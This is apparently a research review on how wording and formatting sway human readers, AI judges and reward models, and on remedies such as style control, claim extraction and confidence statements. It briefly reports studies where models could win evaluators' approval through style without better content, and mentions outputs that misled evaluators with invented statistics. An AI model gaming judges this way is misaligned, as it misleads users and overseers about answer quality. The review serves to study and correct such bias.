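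That calculation assumes that wording affects every reader and every claim equally. If some claims gain much more from a memorable version than others, adding readers can't make up for having few claims. If the benefit varies from claim to claim with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, this variation alone gives a study with 40 claims a margin of error of about 0.16 points, nearly as large as the 0.2-point effect. With 160 claims, which the researchers could divide among the readers, the margin would be 0.08 points.

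A bias toward answering "true" is also easier to detect than a change in discrimination. Researchers can estimate c twice as precisely as d' from the same answers, because c is half of a sum and d' is a whole difference. A study could therefore establish that c shifted but not whether readers had become slightly worse at telling true from false.

### Style control in public rankings

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by visitors' votes on pairs of answers. Visitors see each answer as the model wrote it, so a model could rise in the ranking by writing in a style they like. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (August 2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced style control to estimate how much of a model's score comes from style.

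The ordinary ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, as reward models do, but with a strength β for each AI model in place of a score for each response. Style control adds terms for differences in style:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^(–s)), where s = β(A) – β(B) + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + γ₃x₃ + γ₄x₄

The four x's are the differences in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists. The γ's measure how strongly each difference affects votes. The regression estimates the β's and γ's together by finding the values that best predict which response won each comparison.

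Li and colleagues divide each difference in length by the combined length of the two answers. A 20-token gap therefore counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40.

Suppose two models are equally good but one always writes answers twice as long, so its length difference is 0.33. If the coefficient for length is 1.2 (an invented value), the extra length adds 0.4 to s, and the longer answers win 60% of the votes. The ordinary ranking would count that 60% as evidence that the wordier model is better, whereas style control attributes it to length.

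When Li and colleagues applied the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On a subset of hard questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place and Llama-3.1-405B rose to third. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

Style control has since become normal practice. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the site stopped using style control to rank models that search the web, because style affected votes differently there. This implies that style control was the default for ordinary chat. In May 2026, after it started counting votes from comparisons inserted into existing conversations, Arena added two corrections unrelated to style. They adjust for voters' tendency to favor the answer on the left and for the advantage of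 a model from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier replies. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes another public ranking with style control.

The original four features can't detect the kinds of phrasing that matter most here. "Woes unite foes" and "Woes unite enemies" each have three words and no formatting, so the adjustment would treat them as having the same style. Two answers of equal length could also differ greatly in their use of rhyme, antithesis or aphorism.

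The regression can include any feature that researchers can count. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended it to emojis and emotional tone. But a single total for all rhetorical figures would not work well. In Bakhshi's comparison, models used more three-part phrases than experts but fewer rhetorical questions, and the two differences would nearly cancel in the total. Each figure needs its own count, and the accuracy of the counts depends on the program that detects the figures.

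### Do model judges prefer style to accuracy?

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five model judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with Markdown formatting such as headers and bullet points. An unbiased judge would call every pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the formatted answer minus the share in which it chose the plain one.

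| Judge | Bias toward formatting |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 |

Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it might be reasonable. To compare the model judges with people, Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five model judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. This suggests that most of those models value formatting more than people do, though two people are too few to represent readers in general, and all five models are older ones.

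In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite answers to make them longer, more structured, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, then compared the preferences of reward models and model judges with those of people. They collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs of answers per feature. Overall, the models' preferences conflicted with those of the majority of human raters in 39.4% of cases. The reward models disagreed with people most about jargon and vagueness, in more than half of the pairs, and least about lists, in about 15%, because people liked lists too.

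These two studies show that judges care about style, but in neither does a judge have to choose between a well-presented falsehood and a plain truth. RM-Bench, a test by Liu and colleagues, includes this choice. Each question has a correct and an incorrect answer, both written in a short version, a detailed version and a detailed version with Markdown. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons. The correct answer is more elaborate in the easy comparisons, the styles match in the normal ones, and the incorrect answer is more elaborate in the hard ones.

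| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model did worse than the 50% expected from guessing when style favored the wrong answer. SOLAR had the opposite bias and did best when the correct answer was the plainer one. These results date from 2024, but the problem persists. In *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), a reward model trained on ordinary preference data scored 87.6%, 70.6% and 42.4%. The best judge in *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reached 76.1% over all RM-Bench comparisons, but an overall average can't show how much a judge relies on style, because gains on the easy comparisons can offset losses on the hard ones.

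The elaborate answers in RM-Bench also contain more information. In the chat questions, the short correct answers averaged 40 tokens and the detailed incorrect ones 406. A detailed answer with one factual error may also contain many true statements. Choosing it over a short correct answer is still a mistake on the test, but it may reflect a preference for more information rather than for better phrasing.

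The most informative study on phrasing, *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), kept the answer fixed and changed the explanation that came with it. Fourteen model judges received questions about medical images, charts and other pictures, with 84 correct and 96 incorrect candidate answers, and had to check each answer against the picture.

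| Explanation | Incorrect answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Like the invented readers, the judges accepted more answers, both correct and incorrect. Their average c moved toward acceptance by 0.39 to 0.45, about twice as far as in the invented example, and their d' did not clearly change. Accuracy fell by less than two points, so measuring only accuracy would have missed most of the effect. However, two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more incorrect answers with an explanation than without one.

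On average, persuasive language added nothing to the effect of a plain justification. Cai and colleagues used 41 persuasion techniques and had three models rate how much persuasive rhetoric each technique produced. Techniques with more rhetoric did not mislead the judges more (the correlation was 0.00). A generic explanation with no specific support for the answer made judges slightly less accepting, so they seem to have responded to apparent reasons more than to style. However, the average rhetoric ratings ranged only from about 1.8 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. The techniques were also ways of arguing, such as threats, so the experiment doesn't test whether an aphorism would sway a judge.

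Another result suggests that ordinary rewording has little effect. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), two judges had to find the step where a piece of work first went wrong. When a model reworded the reasoning at that step, GPT-4.1's accuracy changed by 1.4 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 0.35 points. Neither change was distinguishable from zero, but the margins of error were three to four points, so small effects are possible. The rewording was also not meant to make the reasoning more memorable.

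If judges rewarded style heavily, a model could win their approval without improving in other ways. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. A bias toward style could explain this, but judges could also be responding to real qualities that those measures leave out.

### Testing a judge with matched pairs

Researchers can also use the matched pairs from an experiment on readers to test a model judge. In the simplest test, they show the judge one claim at a time and ask whether it is true. They then calculate d' and c for each wording, so they can compare the judge directly with human readers.

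In a second test, the judge chooses between a true claim and a false one. The design follows RM-Bench but varies phrasing instead of length and formatting. The true claim has the memorable wording in the easy comparisons, and the false claim has it in the hard ones. The gap between the two scores measures the influence of wording. If the invented readers chose using the same impressions of each claim, they would be right about 81% of the time in the easy comparisons, 77% when both claims had plain wording, and 72% in the hard ones. This 9-point gap would be far smaller than the 45-point gap that Wang and colleagues found for length and formatting.

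The judge should see each pair of answers in both orders, because otherwise a preference for the first answer could look like a preference for its style. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) measures style bias by putting a bullet in front of an answer, but it always shows the two versions in the same order, so it can't rule out this problem. It also warns that the result depends on the length of the answer. Length matters for phrasing too, because a rhyme is a large part of a six-word claim and a tiny part of a 300-word answer. Researchers who want to know how a judge grades full answers therefore have to put the claims into full answers.

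*Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, checks each judge by mixing in answers that a competent judge should reject, showing them unlabeled and in both orders, and counting how often the judge fails to reject them. If a judge fails more than a quarter of the time on a question, the test stops using its pass or fail verdicts for that question. Testing a judge that can't tell which of two plainly worded claims is true would similarly show little about how wording affects accuracy.

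Researchers should also count how often rewording changes a verdict in each direction. If memorable wording turned ten right verdicts wrong and ten wrong verdicts right, accuracy would stay the same even though the wording had changed 20 verdicts. People should judge the same pairs to show whether wording influences the model judge more easily than the readers it stands in for, as in the studies by Soumik and by Bharadwaj and colleagues.

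### What can go wrong

A paraphrase can change the claim without anyone noticing. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate their length feature with a sentence saying that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version specifies "at least 30 minutes daily", names jogging and cycling, and mentions the stress hormone cortisol. A reader could reasonably prefer the longer version because it is more informative, so a judge that chooses it isn't necessarily responding to length.

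Models that write paraphrases may also make changes they weren't asked to make. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this with film reviews in *RATE*. They added typing errors to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite one so that it began with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typing errors. The reward model's score rose from –7.6 to –5.6, but the change of first letter may not explain the rise.

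Reber and colleagues solve this by rewriting the text twice. When GPT-4o changed the review back to begin with a vowel, the errors stayed corrected and the score stayed at –5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that the first letter makes no difference. Reber and colleagues applied the method to several leading reward models and found that the models' apparent preference for length may be mostly a product of naively comparing originals with their rewrites.

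The method works if the rewriter makes the same unwanted changes in both directions. For aphorisms, that depends on whether one starts from the plain claim or the aphorism. Suppose a model turns "Cold often makes bread go stale faster" into a rhyme and drops "often". If it then turns the rhyme back into plain prose, the result will probably lack "often" too, so the last two versions will match. If the model starts from an aphorism, it may add a qualification when it explains the line in prose, as Menninghaus and colleagues did with some German proverbs, and drop it when it restores the aphorism, so the last two versions will differ in content. Starting from plain claims and comparing each memorable version with the plain one made from it would therefore be safer. The researchers would then have to recheck whether the claims are true, since dropping "often" can make a true claim false.

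Rewriting twice doesn't remove a habit that appears only in one kind of text. If a model's plain sentences are full of "rather than", readers may find the phrase annoying and rate them lower, which would make the memorable versions look better by comparison. Having several people and models write the pairs would show whether the result depends on the writer. Cai and colleagues tried something similar with explanations from a second model, and those explanations misled the judges about as much.

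Statistical adjustment has the opposite weakness, because it can remove real quality along with style. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational and that longer answers may be better. For instance, answers that work through a hard problem step by step are probably longer and more often correct. The regression would then attribute some of the reasoning's value to length, and models that reason carefully would lose credit for it. Arena notes a similar problem for emotional tone, which may correlate with the quality of an answer.

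Length can reflect quality. Soumik's data include 25 pairs in which one answer was cut short, and each of the five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time. That preference was correct, but an adjustment for length would count part of it as bias. *Chronologic* argues more generally that style and substance overlap, because an answer meant for a particular social setting has to be worded appropriately for it.

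Wang and colleagues' results show how to check whether an adjustment for style has gone too far. They reweighted their reward model's training data to make the model rely less on style. Its score rose by 14.2 points on the hard RM-Bench comparisons and fell by 14.0 on the easy ones. A fall on the easy comparisons would be expected even if the model judged content as well as before, because style had been pointing to the correct answer there. The normal comparisons are a better guide because both answers have the same style. The score on those fell by 1.5 points, so the adjustment removed much of the reliance on style and only a little of the ability to recognize a correct answer.

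## What reduces the effect, and at what cost?

The most direct remedy for readers is a warning about wording. In their 2000 rhyme study, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh gave a warning that reduced the advantage of rhyming sayings, although the shorter Croatian version of the warning had a less certain effect. Most other experiments with warnings concern repetition, which also raises belief in a claim without making it more likely to be true.

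A remedy can lower belief in false claims by helping readers tell them from true ones or only by making readers doubt everything, so lowering that belief doesn't necessarily make the remedy a good one.

### Warnings and first judgments

*Only half of what I'll tell you is true* (Jalbert, Newman and Schwarz, 2020) reports three experiments in which warning people beforehand that some statements might be false cut the illusory truth effect by more than half. The warning still made a difference three to six days later. Many experiments on repetition include such a warning in their instructions, so they probably underestimate how much repetition affects people who get no warning. In a meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, 163 of the 204 effects they could classify came with a warning or a similar cue.

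Repetition raises belief in true and false statements alike, so a warning that cancels its effect lowers belief in both. In the first experiment of *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect* (Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani, 2026), a warning that half of the statements were false lowered people's ratings of repeated statements but not of new ones. The warning therefore reduced the credit people gave statements for being familiar, without making them more doubtful in general.

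In the second experiment, everyone got the warning, but the obscure statements appeared among either blatantly true or blatantly false ones. People found both new and repeated obscure statements more credible when they appeared among true ones. The result was the same in a third experiment without any warning. So the surrounding statements changed how much people trusted both new and repeated statements, while the warning reduced only the effect of repetition. A good warning about phrasing would lower belief in well-phrased claims only to the level of plain ones.

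Judging each claim on first reading can remove the effect of repetition entirely, at least for a while. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, showed people 60 statements about products with invented brand names. Some statements were labeled as advertising, some as scientific findings, and the rest had no label. After about a minute of arithmetic, people rated the truth of these statements and 60 new ones.

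In the first experiment, 527 people first read the statements without judging their truth. They later rated the repeated statements as truer than new ones, and the labels made no reliable difference, even for people who had seen mostly advertising. In the second experiment, 519 people judged the truth of each statement as they first read it, and later rated repeated and new statements about equally true.

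Bell and colleagues suggest that people who judge a statement store a mental tag of "true" or "false" with it and can sometimes recall the tag. This would explain why people in the second experiment rated the advertising statements slightly lower than the other repeated ones. But people forget such tags, and in an earlier study that Bell and colleagues cite, a week's delay brought back the effect of repetition. The brands were fictional, so the experiments can't show whether judging each statement helped people believe the true ones.

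A writer can also weaken the effect of repetition by phrasing an uncertain claim as a question. Mattavelli and colleagues found that this works even when the claim is a question only the first time people read it. However, a model that replies with a question doesn't give users the answer they usually want.

### Better judgment or more doubt?

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested a warning about the accuracy of a language model's answers. Each of 419 Americans read 18 answers from GPT-3.5: six accurate, six with subtle inventions and six with obvious ones. About half of the participants saw a warning with every answer, modeled on ChatGPT's own, that responses "may contain inaccurate information". The warning lowered accuracy ratings for both kinds of false answer without significantly lowering them for accurate ones. The difference was small, but it is consistent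 with the warning improving people's judgment.

The false answers also differed from the accurate ones in style. In one case, the subtle version added "surprisingly" and changed white to a "pale violet hue", while the obvious version mentioned a "closely guarded secret of space agencies worldwide". Warned readers may have reacted to the sensational language, which would not help them spot a false answer written in plain prose.

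Broader campaigns against misinformation seem to make people more doubtful in general. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, showed people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong a fact-check, tips for spotting misinformation or news coverage of the problem. The 6,127 participants, including a control group, then rated true and false claims. Nearly all of the interventions lowered belief in false claims, but they lowered belief in true ones too, most clearly in the United States and Poland. Hoes and colleagues had designed alternative versions to avoid this, such as tips for spotting bias instead of fake news, but most of those also lowered belief in true claims.

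A warning leads readers to reject more true claims when a larger share of the claims are true. In the invented example used earlier to explain signal detection, memorable wording raised readers' acceptance of true claims from 70% to 76% and of false ones from 30% to 38%. Suppose a warning exactly undoes this. If half of the claims are true, then for every 100 claims readers accept 3 fewer true ones and 4 fewer false ones, so they become slightly more accurate. If 90% are true, they accept about 5 fewer true claims and only 1 fewer false one. The warning makes readers less accurate whenever more than 57% of the claims are true.

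That calculation treats both mistakes as equally bad, but accepting a false claim about a medicine's dose may be much worse than doubting a true one. In the invented case, though, the underlying problem is that readers accept only 70% of the true claims from a source that is right 90% of the time. They would do better to trust all of its claims more, however it words them.

### Checking claims before reading the prose

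Evaluators can keep an answer's wording from affecting judgments of its accuracy by having one person or model list the claims and another check each claim without seeing the original text. Suppose a model answers a question about storing bread like this: "The fridge is where bread goes to die. Cold doesn't preserve a loaf, it ages it, because going stale is simply drying out. If you won't finish it this week, freeze it."

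| Extracted claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Bread goes stale faster in a refrigerator than at room temperature. | True |
| Refrigeration does not help bread keep in any way. | False, because it slows mold |
| Bread goes stale only because it dries out. | False, because its starch also crystallizes, even in a sealed bag |
| Bread goes stale faster in the cold because it dries out faster. | False, because cold speeds up the crystallizing |
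| Freezing keeps bread from going stale for longer. | True |

Two of the five claims are true. A rater might well have approved the original, because its striking first line and practical advice are right and the mistakes are in the explanation between them.

The method's main weakness is handling ambiguous wording, as the second row shows. "Doesn't preserve" might refer only to staleness, in which case the model made no mistake. The extractor has to choose one reading or list both. It also has to treat "because" as a separate claim, as in the fourth row, since two statements can both be true even if the connection between them is false. Some lines, including most aphorisms, are too vague to check, so the extractor should mark them as uncheckable rather than invent a precise claim.

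The share of true claims is a poor score by itself. Adding five trivial truths about bread would raise this answer from 40% to 70% without correcting anything, so an evaluator should also count the errors and consider how much each one matters.

Cai and colleagues' model judges were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they saw no explanations, so hiding the prose doesn't guarantee better checking. The benefit of extraction therefore depends on whether the checker has good evidence to compare the claims with.

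### Grading a plain rewrite

An evaluator can also grade an answer alongside a plain rewrite of it. If the original scores 8 and the rewrite 6, the wording may account for the two points. But this comparison only works if the rewrite keeps the content. A model might turn "going stale is simply drying out" into "bread goes stale as it dries out," a weaker claim that is much easier to defend.

Changes in substance seem fairly uncommon but not negligible when a model rewrites a text's style. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, had a model rewrite descriptions of scientific ideas in different styles. Two people who checked a sample judged that the substance survived in 95% of the 40 versions that removed rhetorical packaging, and in 87.5% of the 40 that added the most hype.

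The closest test of rewriting as a remedy comes from mathematics grading. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 solutions by real students that a model judge had graded very inaccurately, and rewrote them in a standard format with the same reasoning. The judge's grades were still very inaccurate for 88.9% of them, so the grading improved on only eight. Some of those eight might have improved by chance, because the researchers chose cases with large grading errors. The judge apparently had trouble following the students' reasoning, which a change of style can't fix. The students' solutions were also less polished than a model's prose, so the test doesn't show what happens when a rewrite removes polish.

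### Separate scores and instructions to ignore style

Scoring accuracy and style separately takes less work than rewriting. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* uses a prompt that has a model judge compare two responses on fluency, ignore accuracy, and call a tie when both are fully fluent, so that neither wins for extra polish. A companion prompt covers relevance and excludes style, elegance and persuasiveness.

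*Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) applies the same idea to 480 data analyses by language models. A judge that has the correct interpretation marks whether each analysis reached a wrong conclusion. If the conclusion is right, the judge also marks whether the analysis uses language that is too positive or too negative, such as celebratory language about a confounded result. An analysis that is both wrong and celebratory therefore counts only as wrong, although persuasive language does the most harm when the conclusion is wrong. Scoring the tone of every analysis would avoid this.

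The easiest method is to tell raters to ignore form. Ji and colleagues tested a version of this on model judges. Their benchmark has 600 ideas from research papers, each in 15 variants. Some variants change only the style, while others remove the supporting substance, introduce a flaw or add information. The table gives averages for four general-purpose judges.

| Method | Score change due to style | Stronger idea scored higher | Stronger plain idea beat weaker ornate one |
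|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 0.566 | 50.4% | 55.4% |
| Told to consider the influence of style first | 0.581 | 55.1% | 57.1% |
| Given a report on style by a trained module | 0.501 | 75.9% | 89.9% |

A tie counts as a failure in the last two columns, so scores near 50% don't mean the judges were guessing. The instruction made little difference on average, but it had opposite effects on different judges. Qwen3.5-27B preferred the stronger plain idea 57% of the time without the instruction and 77% with it, while the smaller Qwen3.5-4B fell from 90% to 77%. Anyone who uses such an instruction should test it on the judge they plan to use.

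Before the judge evaluates a text, the trained module identifies its style, estimates how far it departs from neutral wording, and recommends what to discount. The module improved the judges' recognition of substance much more than it reduced their sensitivity to style. However, some of the benchmark's variants are deliberately hollow or flawed. If the module has learned to recognize those too, its output may indicate which ideas are weak as well as which are ornately worded.

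The first column can mislead if read alone. One judge, OpenReviewer, had a style effect of only 0.078 in one setting, but it never scored the stronger idea higher. It gave nearly the same score to everything. Researchers who reward a judge only for ignoring style could end up with one that also ignores content.

### Corrections in training

Developers have corrected reward models for other surface features, of which length is the best studied. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite research that attributes much of the measured gain from preference training to longer responses. They also cite two corrections from 2024, one to the preference-training objective and one to the reward model.

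The simplest length correction subtracts the amount that length alone is estimated to add to a response's reward. If 100 extra tokens add 0.3 to the reward of equally good responses, the developer subtracts 0.3 per 100 tokens. A 500-token answer must then score more than 0.9 higher than a 200-token one before the correction to rank higher after it. The correction's accuracy, like that of style control in public rankings, depends on separating the effect of length from that of the useful content that often comes with it. Wang and colleagues' reweighted reward model suggests that this separation is possible for length and formatting.

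A phrase is harder to correct than length, because other phrases can do the same job. Zamaraeva and colleagues expect that suppressing "rather than" would move the contrast into another form, as happened in GPT-6-sol's revisions. But when three Claude models revised their drafts, they removed "rather than" from 158 sentences and replaced it with another form of antithesis in only 29. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did use "X, not Y" more often after revision, but mostly in new sentences.

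The figures are only indirect evidence about a penalty, because these models were responding to criticism of their methods and nobody had penalized the phrase. A developer who tried a penalty would need to count all the related forms. Zamaraeva and colleagues describe an industry study by Druck and colleagues that counted them all, and put the rate for GPT-6 Astra at roughly 12 times the human rate.

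Boggia tested several ways to reduce emphatic corrections ("not X, but Y") in Italian texts. The table gives uses per 10,000 words. The experiments used different models and prompts, so the starting rates differ.

| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One-line instruction, speeches | 39.6 | 10.9 |
| One-line instruction, argumentative essays | 56.9 | 17.2 |
| One-line instruction, promotional texts | 32.3 | 16.8 |
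| Choosing the plainest of six drafts | 59.9 | 20.9 |
| Rewriting the draft | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning on plain responses | 75.4 | 1.7 |

The reduction for promotional texts could easily be due to chance. Boggia argues that developers should aim for the human rate in each genre rather than zero, because a correction often makes an argument clearer. His fine-tuning changes a small, detachable set of parameters whose influence users can adjust. At three-quarters strength, the rate in argumentative essays was 12.3, close to his figure of about 12 for human writers. But at one-quarter strength, the rate in promotional texts rose from 68.5 to 96.0, so each setting needs its own test.

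The human target is doubtful because Boggia's detector makes far more errors on human text than on model text. If similar errors affect these rates, the true human rates are only about 2 per 10,000 words, and the instructed models still used the rhetorical figure roughly four to seven times as often as people do in speeches and essays. Boggia also didn't measure whether the plainer texts kept their meaning or whether readers found them less credible.

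### Matching the force of wording to the evidence

Developers could also train or instruct models to sound only as sure as the evidence allows. This aim is not new. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic described an assistant that should be helpful, honest and harmless, and UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, defines honesty partly as models knowing "what they (don't) know" and expressing uncertainty.

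Asking a model in general terms to be careful can make its writing look more careful. Zamaraeva and colleagues told models revising their own papers to adjust claims honestly if they couldn't run new experiments. In the papers they sampled, the share of "rather than" phrases that disavowed a stronger claim rose from 11% to 23% for Claude and from 6% to 26% for GPT-6-sol. Some of these disavowals may usefully limit a claim. But one reader found "rather than" annoying more than twice as often in Claude's revisions as in its first drafts, and the increase in disavowals accounted for most of the difference.

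Asking for a stated level of confidence seems to have fewer side effects. Compared with an instruction to be helpful, it multiplied the odds of "instead of" in the UltraFeedback responses by 0.79 and of "not only … but" by 0.72, and it also lowered the odds of "rather than". A stated level can also be checked against how often the answers are right. If the answers a model calls 90% certain are right nine times in ten, readers are justified in trusting them to that degree. If only six in ten are right, the stated confidence gives the answers unearned credibility, and it looks more precise than a word like "definitely".

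### What plain wording would cost

Memorable wording helps true claims as well as false ones. Schwarz, Newman and Leach (2016), in *Making the truth stick & the myths fade*, advise people correcting misinformation to make the truth as easy to process as possible. They warn that repeating a false story, or illustrating it with anecdotes and pictures, can make people more likely to believe it later. One of their examples is a rumor from 2000 that bananas carried flesh-eating bacteria. By their advice, the headline "Bananas are safe to eat" would be better than one that calls flesh-eating bananas a myth. Making a mostly accurate model's wording forgettable would mainly make true claims harder to remember.

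Plain wording can also mislead, and a penalty on rhetoric would not have prevented the invented statistics in Wen and colleagues' study. Speakers can even use plainness to persuade. Boggia points out that Quintilian, a Roman teacher of rhetoric, recommended pretending to reconsider one's words so that the speech seems unprepared and the speaker less calculating. If readers learned to distrust polished writing, a model trained for their approval could learn to sound unrehearsed.

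Penalizing style may also penalize clarity. In Ji and colleagues' benchmark, style changed the judges' clarity scores more than any of their other scores. Ji and colleagues count this as bias, but a verbose version of an idea is less clear, and a judge should give it a lower clarity score. Errors can also be harder to detect in unclear output, as with the hard-to-read programs in Wen and colleagues' study.

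Checking the claims separately from the prose avoids all of these objections. It catches plainly worded falsehoods as readily as elegant ones, and it gives developers no reason to remove a clear or memorable sentence that is true. When accuracy is scored separately, raters can openly reward good writing, and they should prefer the clearer of two equally accurate answers. Extracting and checking claims takes work, so the method is more practical for training and evaluation than for a reader in the middle of a conversation. Having the model state its confidence also avoids these objections, provided that someone regularly compares that confidence with how often the model is right.

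The case for penalizing particular phrases is weaker. Penalties may make models less tiresome to read, which is a good enough reason to use them sparingly, but there is little evidence that they would stop readers from believing false claims. General warnings are the hardest to defend for a source that is usually right. A reader who can't check everything would do better to question only the claims she intends to act on, and to judge whether they are true when she first reads them.
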